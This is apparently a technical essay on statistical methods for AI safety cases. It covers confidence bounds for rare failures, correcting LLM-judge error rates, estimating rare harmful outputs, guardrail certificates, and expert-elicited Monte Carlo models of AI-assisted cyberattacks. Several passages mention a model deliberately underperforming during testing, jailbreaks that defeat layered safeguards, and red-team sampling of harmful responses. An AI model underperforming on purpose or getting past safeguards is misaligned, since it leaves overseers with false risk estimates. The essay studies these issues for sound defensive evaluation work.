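Suppose a system fails once in 10,000 runs on average, and a developer tests it 1,000 times. The chance of seeing no failure is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 90%. All the results are then identical, so the estimated failure rate is zero and the estimated variance is zero too. The standard error, which is the standard uncertainty of an average taken from a sample, follows from the observed share of failures p̂ in n runs:

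$$\sqrt{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)/n}$$

If the true failure rate is 0.01% and a developer runs 1,000 trials, about 90% of such tests contain no failures. Then p̂ = 0, and the estimated standard error is also zero, as it would be for any n. The other 10% of tests contain at least one failure, usually exactly one, which gives an estimate of 0.1% ± 0.1%. So the developer gets either zero or at least ten times the true rate. The estimates are right on average, but no single test of this size can give an estimate close to the true rate.

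No later step in the calculation corrects a variance of zero. The Cantelli limit is then zero too, so the true rate exceeds it in 90% of tests. Entering one factor as 0 ± 0 also makes the whole five-factor chain 0 ± 0.

The Clopper–Pearson limit avoids the problem because it never estimates a variance. It is the highest failure rate at which a test with so few failures would still have a 5% chance of happening. For a test with no failures, that means solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05:

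$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 1,000 runs without a failure, the limit is 0.3%. If the developer repeated the whole test many times, the limit would fall below the true rate at most 5% of the time. A two-sided 95% interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error on each side, so its upper end is higher, at about 3.7/n.

A failure rate of 0.3% means 3,000 failures over a million uses, while the true rate in this example would cause 100. To bring the limit down to 100 per million, the developer needs 30,000 runs without a failure, and a system that fails once in 10,000 runs has only a 5% chance of achieving that. To have a 90% chance, a system would have to fail no more than about 3.5 times in a million.

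A Bayesian calculation can supply both a mean and a variance, whereas a Clopper–Pearson limit cannot serve as either. With a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, 1,000 runs without a failure give a mean of 0.1% and a standard deviation of 0.1%. The coefficient of variation is 1, as in the five-factor chain.

But with no failures in the data, the mean depends heavily on the prior. The Jeffreys prior, another common default, puts more weight on rates near 0 and 1 and halves the mean to 0.05%. If all four probabilities in the chain came from tests like this, switching to the Jeffreys prior would cut the estimated risk by a factor of 16.

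### Normal-theory intervals in language-model evaluations

Most error bars on AI benchmarks are the observed average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. They rely on the central limit theorem (CLT) to justify assuming a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, 2025) tested how well this works for small benchmarks. They drew 100 success rates at random between 0 and 1, and for each rate they simulated 200 test sets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). This gave them 80,000 test sets with known true success rates, and they repeated each experiment five times.

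With 100 questions, the 95% interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and less often with smaller test sets. Bootstrap intervals, which resample the observed results with replacement, also contained it too rarely. Resampling cannot help when a test has no failures, because every resample has none either. A Bayesian interval with a uniform prior and the Wilson interval both came close to the intended coverage at every size. The Wilson interval also uses the bell curve but calculates the standard error from each candidate rate instead of from the observed share, so the interval still has width when the observed share is zero.

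The shortfall of 2.5 points is an average over all success rates, and coverage can be much worse at the rates close to zero that safety tests deal with. With a true failure rate of 1% and 100 runs, 37% of tests contain no failures. The normal-theory interval then shrinks to a point at zero and misses the true rate, so its overall coverage is only 63%. The Wilson interval covers the true rate in 92% of these tests, and when it misses, it lies too high, which is the safer mistake for an upper limit.

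Bowyer and his co-authors accept using the CLT for benchmarks with thousands of questions. But when failures are rare, the number of failures matters more than the number of runs. A thousand runs with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 give a worse interval than a hundred runs with a failure rate of 1 in 100.

They also prefer Wilson and Bayesian intervals to Clopper–Pearson, which they consider too wide. That complaint is fair for a benchmark score, but a slightly too wide interval is arguably better for a safety case that needs an upper limit.

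### Which questions a score is about

Testers often run each prompt several times, and the runs are then not independent evidence about prompts in general. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report that NIST issued in February as AI 800-3, addresses this problem and separates two quantities that a single score can stand for. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the benchmark's fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions.

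An invented safety example shows how much the choice matters. A developer runs each of 100 attack prompts ten times. Five prompts succeed every time and the other 95 never do, so 5% of the 1,000 runs are harmful.

- For these 100 prompts, further runs would give the same answers, and the standard error is zero.
- If the developer treats all 1,000 runs as independent, the standard error is 0.7 percentage points.
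- For the wider population of similar prompts, the developer has only 100 independent results, and the standard error is 2.2 points.

The same thing happens when no attack succeeds. If the system always responds to a given prompt the same way, 1,000 runs spread over 100 prompts support an upper limit of 3% on the attack success rate across the wider population of prompts. Treating the runs as independent would wrongly give a limit of 0.3%.

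Keller and colleagues recommend a generalized linear mixed model. It treats the difficulty of each question as a random draw from a common distribution, and estimates that distribution together with each AI model's underlying ability. They tried it on 22 language models and three benchmarks. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, the usual standard error made the intervals for benchmark accuracy much too wide. For generalized accuracy, the usual intervals were valid, but running each question more times made them narrower, and the mixed model made them narrower still. The estimates themselves hardly changed.

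The usual method was therefore too cautious in that comparison, unlike in the simulations with few questions. But intervals were wider for generalized accuracy than for benchmark accuracy, and some pairs of models that differed significantly on the fixed questions did not do so on the larger population of questions.

The mixed model also splits the variance into differences between questions and inconsistency on the same question. Some of the language models averaged about 83% on both word problems about tables and questions about logical fallacies. On the table problems, they were more consistent on each question but varied more between questions. A tester with a fixed budget therefore learns more from new questions when testing table problems, while repeated runs are more worthwhile for logical fallacies.

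The mixed model gives narrower intervals but makes more assumptions about the data. The wider population also contains only questions similar to those in the benchmark. A developer who wrote the 100 attack prompts in-house can therefore generalize only to prompts the same people might have written.

### Correcting for an imperfect judge

People rarely read every response in a large test. Usually a language model acts as a judge and flags the responses it considers harmful. The share it flags is not the harm rate, because the judge misses some harmful responses and flags some harmless ones. Suppose a developer has these results:

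- The judge flags 40 of 2,000 test responses.
- Of 400 responses that people have labelled harmless, it passes 394.
- Of 100 responses that people have labelled harmful, it catches 80.

The share of harmful responses a judge catches is its sensitivity, $s_1$, here 0.80. The share of harmless responses it passes is its specificity, $s_0$, here 0.985. If θ is the true harm rate, the judge should flag a share p = θs₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − s₀) of all responses. Solving for θ gives a correction that epidemiologists have used since 1978 for imperfect medical tests:

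$$\hat\theta = \frac{p + s_0 - 1}{s_0 + s_1 - 1} = \frac{0.02 - 0.015}{0.80 - 0.015} = 0.64\%$$

At that rate, about 30 of the 40 flags are false alarms and only about ten are real.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the delta method to get the variance:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\hat\theta)^2\,\dfrac{s_0(1-s_0)}{m_0} + \hat\theta^2\,\dfrac{s_1(1-s_1)}{m_1}}{(s_0+s_1-1)^2}$$

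Here n is the number of test responses (2,000), m₀ the number of harmless ones (400) and m₁ the number of harmful ones (100). The standard uncertainty is 0.87 percentage points, so the plain 95% interval is −1.1% to 2.3%, although a harm rate cannot be negative. Lee and colleagues adjust the interval for small samples by adding a few imaginary results to each count. This gives −1.4% to 2.3%, which they then cut off at zero.

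Monte Carlo simulation does not by itself prevent negative values. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) applies the same correction by drawing the flagged share, the sensitivity and the specificity from Bayesian distributions with a Jeffreys prior. With the developer's numbers, that method gives −1.5% to 2.1%, and about 26% of the draws are negative. In those draws, the false-alarm rate is higher than the share of responses flagged, which is impossible if both describe the same judge on the same kind of response. They occur because the simulation draws the two rates independently.

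Discarding the impossible draws puts the lower end just above zero and raises the upper end by about a tenth of a point. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses an AI judge to decide whether two peer reviewers raised similar points, sets negative estimates to zero instead.

All these methods put the upper end between 2.1% and 2.3%, so the delta method is good enough for an upper limit in this example. As a rough check, even if the judge never raised a false alarm, the corrected rate would be only 2% divided by 0.8, or 2.5%. The delta method is not good enough for the lower end. The data are also compatible with a rate of practically zero, so a developer should not describe 0.64% as a measured harm rate.

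In the variance formula, the 400 harmless responses contribute about 79% of the total, the 2,000 test responses 21% and the 100 harmful responses almost nothing, so the next step is to label more harmless responses. Labelling 1,600 instead of 400 would narrow the interval to −0.5% to 1.7%, if the false-alarm rate stayed the same. Even if the judge's error rates were known exactly, the lower end would still be slightly below zero, because 2,000 test responses are too few for a rate this low.

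The correction gets much less stable when the judge is poor. Its denominator, s₀ + s₁ − 1, is zero for a judge that guesses at random, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that intervals can widen sharply as the denominator shrinks. The delta method has the same problem with any ratio whose denominator is small.

A judge that flags nothing causes the opposite problem. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations with AI agents in which the judge flagged nothing, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The correction recovered none of them. If the judge had also passed every harmless response in its calibration set, the delta formula would give a defect rate of 0 ± 0.

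### Raw judge scores and significance tests

Some researchers skip the correction and treat their judge's scores as human ones because the judge agrees well with people. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, September 2026) argues that this is unsafe. In its simulations, significance tests on raw judge scores produced too many false positives. For many measures of agreement on numeric scores, the risk was highest when agreement was "almost perfect".

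Arawjo's remedy is prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form, the analyst averages the judge's scores over all responses, then adds the average of human score minus judge score on a smaller set that people have also scored. If the judge is too lenient by a constant amount, the second term cancels that error. Arawjo considers a judge worth using when the squared correlation between its scores and human scores is at least 0.4, and too poor to use below 0.2. The accompanying software does not report any statistics with fewer than 15 human labels.

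Fifteen labels may be enough to compare two chatbots, but they are far too few to measure rare harms. If people label 15 random responses and find all of them harmless, the Clopper–Pearson upper limit on the share of harmful responses is 18%. In the example above, harmful responses that the judge misses make up only about 0.13% of the total. A random sample of 500 labelled responses would contain none of them 53% of the time, and the correction would then make no allowance for the judge's misses. Deliberately collecting harmful examples, as in the set of 100, gives a much better estimate of sensitivity. But these examples must resemble the harmful responses in the test, because a judge may catch obvious harm far more often than subtle harm.

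### Bounds that do not need the true variance

The Clopper–Pearson method works for pass-or-fail results. Harm scores can take values in between, and several inequalities bound their average even when the variance is unknown.

Hoeffding's inequality assumes independent results that all lie between 0 and 1. With an observed average x̄, the true average has at most a probability α of exceeding

$$\bar x + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

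The formula contains no variance, so it allows for the largest variance the range permits. The bound is therefore very loose when failures are rare. *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) uses a tighter form that accounts for how close the average is to 0 or 1.

An empirical Bernstein bound uses the sample variance V, but adds a term to cover the possibility that V is too low. One common version is

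$$\bar x + \sqrt{\frac{2V\ln(2/\alpha)}{n}} + \frac{7\ln(2/\alpha)}{3(n-1)}$$

If V is zero, the last term is still there. The table compares the 5% limits after 1,000 runs without a failure.

| Method | Limit |
|---|---|
| Normal theory | 0 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.30% |
| Hoeffding, tighter form | 0.30% |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.86% |
| Hoeffding | 3.9% |

Empirical Bernstein does better when scores vary little and the sample is large. With 10,000 harm scores that average 0.02 and have a standard deviation of 0.02, it gives a limit of 0.0214. The tighter Hoeffding form gives 0.024 and the ordinary one 0.032.

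These bounds on averages require a known range, and the limits grow in proportion to it. If one use can cause up to 10,000 units of harm, then after 1,000 harmless uses the ordinary Hoeffding limit on average harm is still 387 units per use and the empirical Bernstein limit is 86, both too high to be reassuring.

A version of Chebyshev's inequality with estimated moments doesn't require a known range. It bounds the chance that the next result lies k or more sample standard deviations from the sample average, whereas Hoeffding and empirical Bernstein bound the long-run average. It also doesn't require full independence, only exchangeability, which means that the order of the results, including the next one, carries no information. With 1,000 results and k = 10, the bound is 1.1%, slightly above the 1% for known moments. But no choice of k brings the bound below 1 in 1,001, because the next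 result is as likely as any of the other 1,000 to be the most extreme.

All of these methods fail if the analyst ignores dependence between results. For example, the 1,000 runs of 100 prompts are not independent, so an analyst who wants a limit for the wider population should average the runs for each prompt and then use n = 100.

### Outputs too rare to sample

A limit of one in a million would require three million runs without a failure, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate the probability of rare outputs from far fewer runs.

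Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, ran an early test of methods for estimating how often a model would pick a particular word fragment, or token, as its top choice when given random text of a certain kind. They used three small language models and chose tokens whose true probabilities, measured with about four billion samples, were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They allowed each method only 65,536 runs of the model.

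One of the methods was a moment-based estimate. A model gives every token a score and picks the highest. The method records how far a target token's score falls below the top score, calculates the mean and standard deviation of this gap, and uses a bell curve to estimate how often the gap is zero. Wu and Hilton tuned the curve using known probabilities, but it did barely better than guessing the same number for every token. The sample described typical inputs well enough, but the probability being estimated depended on the tail of the distribution.

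Importance sampling did best. It draws inputs that are likely to trigger the token more often than they would normally occur, then gives each one a lower weight to compensate. An input drawn 100 times as often as normal gets a weight of one hundredth.

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* explores a more ambitious use of moments. It approximates the activity in each layer of a neural network by a bell curve with the right means and covariances, and carries those moments forward layer by layer. The researchers hoped to detect catastrophic behaviour without finding an input that causes it, but their methods had not beaten importance sampling when the essay was written. In one of their examples, a catastrophe requires 20 features to be active together, each with probability 1/100. If the features are independent, the probability of catastrophe is 10⁻⁴⁰, but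 if one cause switched on all 20, it would be 1/100.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, July 2026) points out that importance sampling also often returns an estimate of zero for the rarest tokens, because it finds no input that produces them. Wu and Hilton had adjusted such estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would have in a real deployment. Parulekar and Liu's method usually had less bias than the best alternative that avoids zeros. When they penalized underestimates heavily, however, the alternative could score better because it tends to overestimate, which is the kind of error a safety case has good reason to prefer.

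Later work studied larger models and more realistic harms. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests without using any jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely answer to each, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful response. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful response. The researchers also estimated such probabilities with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling needs. They altered the model's internal activity to make it less safe, sampled from the altered version and reweighted the answers.

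Angell and colleagues' estimates apply to one exact wording of a request. Rewording it, even with no intent to attack the model, could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. They therefore also used the statistics of extreme values to predict average and worst-case harm on requests they had not tested. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) had made similar forecasts from the most dangerous prompts in a test set. Such forecasts hold only if the new requests resemble the tested ones.

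*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a prompt leads to an extremely long response. It uses a method that needs no access to a model's internals, and tests it on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ten open models. The method breaks a rare event into stages. If one prompt in ten produces a response over a certain length, one in ten of those passes a greater length, and one in ten of those passes the target, the probability is one in a thousand. At each stage, the method makes small changes to the prompts that got through, to find more like them. As few as 200 runs can be enough for an estimate.

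But the prompts come from a mathematical procedure based on another language model, and changing that model changes the results. Eshra and colleagues tell readers to treat the results as "controlled reference measures", not as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. The results are therefore useful for comparing two models, but not as a factor in a risk estimate.

### Two kinds of guarantee

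These are all estimates, and any of them can be too low. Two other papers from 2026 offer guarantees.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for computing a lower bound on the probability that a model responds harmfully to one fixed prompt. A language model writes one token at a time and assigns a probability to each option, so its possible responses form a branching tree. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities along its branch. The method searches for harmful branches and adds up their probabilities. Unexplored branches can only add to this total, so it cannot exceed the true probability, however badly the search goes.

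In one experiment, the researchers asked a small Llama model for the ingredients of an explosive and counted a response as harmful if it named any of three chemicals. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, ordinary sampling produced no harmful responses, and the two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval was 0 to 5.2%. The new method gave a lower bound of about four in ten million. The true probability could lie anywhere between that bound and 5.2%, which is more than 100,000 times higher.

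A safety case needs the upper end of that range. A lower bound above what a standard allows can show that a model is not safe enough, but a low one does not show that the model is safe. The lower bound also depends on the test for harm. A test that searches for the names of three chemicals will miss harmful responses that don't mention them, and will wrongly flag a refusal that mentions one.

In October, Kang and colleagues provided an upper limit for their system, which checks a response as it is being written using a guardrail, a separate model that scores text for safety. The system goes back and rewrites any passage that looks unsafe. To calculate the limit, they run the system on calibration prompts, average the guardrail's risk scores, and apply either the tighter Hoeffding form or a related binomial bound, whichever gives the smaller limit. The limit held in their experiments, which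 included prompts with added adversarial text.

The certificate limits the guardrail's average score, not the actual harm. If the guardrail gives a dangerous response a low risk score, the system lets it through and the certified risk goes down. Correcting for this would require responses labelled by people, as with any other judge, and the limit would have to include the uncertainty of the correction. The guardrail's error rates would also have to be measured on responses that passed its checks, because those are where its mistakes remain.

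### When the users change

Each of these methods describes a particular source of inputs, such as a benchmark, a mathematical recipe, a single prompt or a calibration set. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 in a developer's test distribution uses a trick that always makes the model fail, and the model never fails otherwise. The true failure rate is then 0.1%. A test of 1,000 random prompts has a 37% chance of containing no example of the trick. If it contains none, the developer reports an upper limit of 0.3%, which is correct.

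Suppose somebody then posts the trick online, and soon 5% of prompts use it. The failure rate rises to 5%, or 50,000 failures in a million uses. The developer made no statistical mistake, and a larger test on the old distribution would only have measured the 0.1% more precisely. A larger k would have covered the new rate only by luck, because that rate depends on what people choose to do, and attackers look for inputs that the test missed.

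A guarantee for a single prompt is even easier to get around, since an attacker only has to reword the prompt. The certificate from Kang and colleagues covers the kinds of adversarial text prepared in advance for its calibration set, but not an attack designed against the finished system.

A developer can prepare for some changes in how people use a system. Suppose a test covers ten categories of request, with 1,000 independent runs in each and no failures. If the developer allows a 0.5% chance of error in each category's limit, or at most 5% in total, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.53% in all ten categories at once. The same limit then holds for any mixture of the ten, as long as the requests within each category stay the same. It does not cover an eleventh category, or a new trick within one of the ten.

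## Monte Carlo models of AI risk and the assumptions they inherit

Tests can supply some of the factors in a misuse estimate, but they can't show how many criminals will attempt an attack next year or how much damage each success will do. Analysts have to ask people for those numbers. SaferAI and outside cybersecurity specialists did this for nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (December 2025). Their models use Monte Carlo propagation, so they don't have to approximate the formula with a tangent or assume a bell curve. They still need input distributions, a formula, and a rule for how the inputs vary together, and any mistake in these carries through to the result.

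### Nine scenarios at three levels of AI

Each model covers one type of attacker, target and method. The models range from hobbyists sending phishing emails to national intelligence services stealing secrets. The seven in between cover data theft, the sale of stolen passwords, denial-of-service attacks, ransomware against small and large firms, and sabotage of small and large infrastructure.

The formula calculates expected damage per year in dollars by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success. The success probability is the product of the probabilities of each step, such as getting into a network and then moving around inside it, given success in the step before.

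The modellers ran every scenario at three levels of AI capability:

- a baseline, in which AI gives attackers no meaningful help;
- the state of the art in October 2025, when the best systems solved 55% of the tasks in Cybench and 12.5% of those in BountyBench, two benchmarks of hacking skill;
- saturation, meaning a hypothetical AI that can reliably do every task in both.

The middle level is now more than a year out of date. All three levels also leave out safeguards, since the modellers assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI's capabilities. This assumption is cautious, but a developer whose safety case relies on safeguards would have to add a factor for the chance that attackers get past them.

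### From a best guess to a distribution

The modellers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. For each factor, each expert imagined an AI that could do a particular benchmark task but nothing harder. They then gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. The group discussed its answers in a workshop, and everyone estimated again.

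One scenario, ransomware against small firms, required 50 such sets of answers from each expert, so the human panel estimated only that one. For the other eight, the modellers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five cybersecurity specialists, and one human expert reviewed its figures. When Claude also estimated the ransomware scenario, its probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but some of its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower.

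The modellers then fitted a distribution to each set of answers. For probabilities, they used a beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1. For quantities such as the number of attackers, they used a PERT distribution, which is a beta distribution stretched between a minimum and a maximum. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) favour these shapes because they are flexible and rule out impossible values.

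The PERT distribution limits how much uncertainty an expert can express. Its mean is (a + 4m + b)/6, where a is the minimum, m is the best guess and b is the maximum. If a can't be negative, b is at most six times the mean, and the coefficient of variation can't exceed √(5/7), or about 0.85. So no single expert in these models can express as much uncertainty about the number of attackers as the five-factor chain assumes for each of its factors.

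Suppose an expert's best guess is 100 attackers, with a 5% chance of fewer than 10 and a 5% chance of more than 10,000. A PERT distribution that matches the best guess and the upper figure has a 5% chance of fewer than about 240, not 10, so fitting software could not match all three figures. A lognormal distribution better fits ranges that span several orders of magnitude. Murray and colleagues mention it as an option for costs, but they used one family of distributions for simplicity.

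### Why the simulation uses one expert at a time

In each trial, the program picks one expert at random and draws every factor from that expert's distributions. Picking a new expert for each factor would have given a different answer.

Suppose two experts estimate the five-factor chain. The optimist puts every factor at half its central value, and the pessimist puts every factor at one and a half times its central value. If the program picks an expert separately for each factor, the average product is exactly 1 times the central estimate, but 30 of the 32 possible combinations are views that neither expert holds. If the program uses one expert's estimates for the whole trial, the product is 0.03 times the central estimate half the time and 7.6 times the other half, which averages 3.8.

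Drawing from one expert at a time therefore preserves the tendency of a pessimist to be pessimistic about everything, which is an important kind of dependence. It does not capture dependence within one expert's uncertainty. An expert who is unsure whether AI will help criminals at all could underestimate every step at once, yet the program draws that expert's factors independently.

### How the spread grows with capability

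In almost every scenario, the distribution of expected annual damage gets wider and flatter as the AI gets more capable. All four factors contribute about equally to the uncertainty, and knowing any one of them would not be enough to determine the total.

Part of this widening is automatic. If better AI tripled the damage in every trial, the standard deviation would also triple, even though relative uncertainty would be unchanged. The modellers made a more informative comparison by rescaling the ransomware distributions so that their middle halves were equally wide. The human experts' upper tail still got heavier at each level of capability, and at both levels of AI use it was long enough to pull the mean above the middle half of the samples. Claude's tail showed no clear pattern. The two groups' estimates of the increase in risk also differed, in places by more than a factor of ten.

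This matters because Claude supplied the estimates for the other eight scenarios. In two of them, espionage and ransomware against large firms, the expected damage fell when attackers got access to 2025's best AI. Claude's stated reasons were that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. The modellers also found that where the baseline range was very skewed, Claude often gave a much narrower and more symmetric range, which by itself lowers the mean.

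The mean of a PERT distribution can fall even when its most likely value rises. If the baseline number of attackers has a minimum of 0, a most likely value of 10 and a maximum of 100, the mean is about 23. Raising the most likely value to 12 but narrowing the range to between 5 and 25 lowers the mean to 13. Anyone who compares two simulated risks should check whether the most likely values changed or only the ranges.

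The spread also covers only uncertainty about expected annual damage, not the variation in damage from year to year. Murray and colleagues note that this probably understates total risk when damage has a fat tail, and they recommend modelling extreme events separately.

### Two safeguards with one unknown failure rate

Suppose a developer runs two safeguards in a row, and an attack succeeds only if both fail. The safeguards are built the same way, so they share one failure rate p, and their failures are independent once p is known. The developer's best estimate of p has a mean of 1% and a coefficient of variation of 2. Multiplying the means gives a 1 in 10,000 chance that both fail.

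As with two requests to one filter, the correct chance is the mean of p²:

$$E[p^2] = \mu^2(1 + c^2) = 0.0001 \times (1 + 4) = 0.0005$$

That is 5 in 10,000, five times as high. Most of it comes from the possibility that p is much larger than 1%, in which case both safeguards are weak.

With three safeguards, multiplying the means gives one in a million. If p has a beta distribution, the correct figure is 43 in a million. The mean and variance no longer determine the answer, because the third moment also depends on the shape of the distribution. A lognormal distribution with the same mean and variance gives 125 in a million, although nearly a third of that comes from impossible failure rates above 100%.

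George Apostolakis and Stan Kaplan pointed out this problem in nuclear risk calculations in 1981. Nuclear engineers call it the state-of-knowledge correlation, because the correlation comes from what the analyst knows, not from the machinery. Song and Kim, in *Model Sensitivity Analysis for the Effect of State-of-Knowledge Correlation*, explain why it is so common in their field. Reactor components rarely fail, so analysts pool the data from similar components and assume they are all equally reliable. An error in the pooled failure rate then affects the estimate for every component. AI developers do much the same if they measure a classifier once and use the result for several layers of defence.

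A simulation corrects this only if the program draws p once per trial and uses that value for both safeguards. If it draws p separately for each safeguard, it returns 1 in 10,000 again, however many trials it runs. Deng (2018) observes that when the analyst ignores this correlation, the simulated mean of a nuclear risk model is often close to the figure calculated from mean inputs. For a product of probabilities, such agreement is therefore not reassuring, because it may only show that the program drew every input independently.

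The mistake can also remove a danger from the model before the simulation starts, because analysts of large systems commonly discard combinations of failures whose estimated probability is below some cutoff. With a cutoff of 2 in 10,000, they would discard the two-safeguard failure at the mistaken estimate of 1 in 10,000 but keep it at the correct value of 5 in 10,000.

Wilson and Hunt (2000) dispute the correction. They argue that the field misunderstands what counts as correlated data and that the standard treatment is overly conservative. They consider it more realistic to treat two components as uncorrelated even when both failure rates come from the same distribution.

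Whether they are right depends on what the distribution describes. If it describes how failure rates vary among many different safeguards, and the developer picked two of them at random, the two rates are independent and multiplying the means is correct. If it describes ignorance about one rate that both safeguards share, the factor of five is correct. Many real cases lie in between. When the two rates have a correlation of r, the factor is 1 + rc², so a correlation of one half gives 3 instead of 5. Two copies of one classifier should have a factor near 5. Two classifiers from different companies probably have a lower factor, though they may share training data.

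The American nuclear industry has written guidance on the problem. A guideline from the research institute EPRI covers it and complements the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's own guideline on probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs), the current version of which is *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017).

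### When nothing is known about dependence

Sometimes an analyst can't say how two failures are related. The Fréchet limits give the full range of possibilities for events A and B:

$$\max(0,\; P(A) + P(B) - 1) \;\le\; P(A \text{ and } B) \;\le\; \min(P(A),\, P(B))$$

If two safeguards each fail 1% of the time, the chance that both fail is anywhere from 0 to 1%. The upper limit applies when they always fail together, for example because the same trick defeats both, and it is a hundred times the 0.01% chance for independent failures. Adding more safeguards with the same failure rate doesn't lower this limit. A developer who wants credit for several layers of defence has to show that different attacks defeat them.

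The effect of dependence reverses when an attacker needs only one of several routes to work. Two independent routes that each succeed half the time give the attacker a 75% chance of getting in. If the routes always succeed or fail together, the chance is 50%, and if one works exactly when the other doesn't, it is 100%. The formula that Murray and colleagues use for alternative routes assumes independence, so it may overestimate or underestimate the attacker's chance of success.

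### Copulas and common causes

An analyst can specify a strength of dependence between full independence and the Fréchet limits. They can do this with a copula, a function that links several distributions into a joint one without changing any of them individually. The simplest common copula, the Gaussian copula, has the same dependence pattern as correlated normal distributions.

The table shows how much this can matter in the five-factor chain. Every factor is lognormal with a mean of 1 and a coefficient of variation of 1, and only the correlation between the logarithms of each pair of factors varies. All values are multiples of the independent chain's mean.

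| Correlation between each pair | Mean risk | 5% limit | 0.1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.8 | 56 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 6.6 | 160 |
| 0.3 | 8 | 17 | 900 |
| 0.5 | 32 | 36 | 3,800 |

A correlation of 0.3 would be hard to notice in most data, yet it multiplies the expected risk by eight. If the analyst assumes independence but the true correlation is 0.3, the risk exceeds the supposed 5% limit 13% of the time and the supposed 0.1% limit 1.9% of the time. The delta method's covariance term would leave the estimated mean at 1 in every row.

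Murray and colleagues decided against copulas for simplicity. They admit, for instance, that more criminals would probably attempt an attack that was more likely to succeed, and that their models don't include this link. In later discussion of the work, the modellers gave the more practical reason that the experts would also have to estimate each copula's parameters, and bad estimates might do more harm than good.

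That is a fair worry, since the human panel already had to give 50 sets of answers. But leaving out the copula sets every correlation to zero, which is also a guess, and an optimistic one for this kind of chain. The table took four calculations and no extra questions for anyone. A modeller could publish results for several trial correlations, as JCGM suggests for the power meter, so that readers can see how much the result depends on the choice.

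A Gaussian copula introduces another problem, because the link between inputs weakens further out in the tail. At a correlation of 0.5, if one input is in its top 1%, the other is in its top 1% about 13% of the time. For the top 0.1%, the figure is only about 5%. A public jailbreak would probably have the opposite effect, linking the most extreme values most strongly.

Murray and colleagues prefer to model a shared cause directly, as a quantity on which several others depend. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the benchmarks understate what an AI can do, and that if they do, all five factors in the chain are twice as high as estimated. The expected risk is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 32, or 7.2 times the original estimate. If each factor instead had an independent 20% chance of doubling, the expected risk would be only about 2.5 times the original estimate.

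Murray and colleagues give a similar example of a shared cause, in which testers fail to bring out everything an AI can do, either through lack of effort or because the AI deliberately underperforms. They have not yet added the probability of this failure to their models, but they expect it would outweigh every other parameter because the failure would push all the estimates down together. The models do handle another shared cause, improvement in the AI, well. They tie every estimate to a benchmark score, so all the factors can respond together when the AI gets better.

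### What more trials cannot correct

A larger simulation describes the model more precisely but does not reduce any difference between the model and the world. The input distributions are the most obvious source of such a difference. Experts often give ranges that are too narrow. If the 90% ranges for the chain's lognormal factors contained the true value only 70% of the time, and the medians were right, each factor's mean would be 1.7 instead of 1, and the mean of the product would be about 14.

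Murray and colleagues tested whether a reviewer would notice bad inputs. They changed three of twelve probabilities in one scenario, rewrote the justifications to match, and told a cybersecurity expert that some values might be false. The expert objected to all three. One change had cut the chance of collecting a victim's files from 90% to 25%, and the expert replied that this step wouldn't be a significant obstacle. Another had raised the chance of gaining administrator rights from 70% to 90%, but the expert said only that the figures felt "a little high".

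This is encouraging for large errors, although the evidence comes from one reviewer who had been warned. Small errors are harder to spot, and they compound when probabilities are multiplied. If an analyst overstates each of ten probabilities by a tenth, no single figure looks wrong, but the product is 2.6 times too high.

Missing scenarios are a larger problem. Murray and colleagues list actors, targets and methods that could combine in 560 ways, and they modelled nine of these combinations, chosen partly because such attacks have been common. The method doesn't cover entirely new kinds of attack. Within each scenario, a "leak" term would normally stand for routes that the modeller hasn't thought of, but Murray and colleagues set it to zero.

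A leak can easily dominate the result. Suppose the modelled route succeeds in one attempt in a million. If there is a 1% chance that an unmodelled route exists, and that route would work once in a hundred attempts, it adds 1 in 10,000 to the probability of success. The modelled route then contributes only about 1% of the total. For risks that a model leaves out, the NRC points to bounding analyses, which usually replace the missing part with a deliberately pessimistic figure. A developer could do this for unmodelled attacks, but would have to defend the figure with little data.

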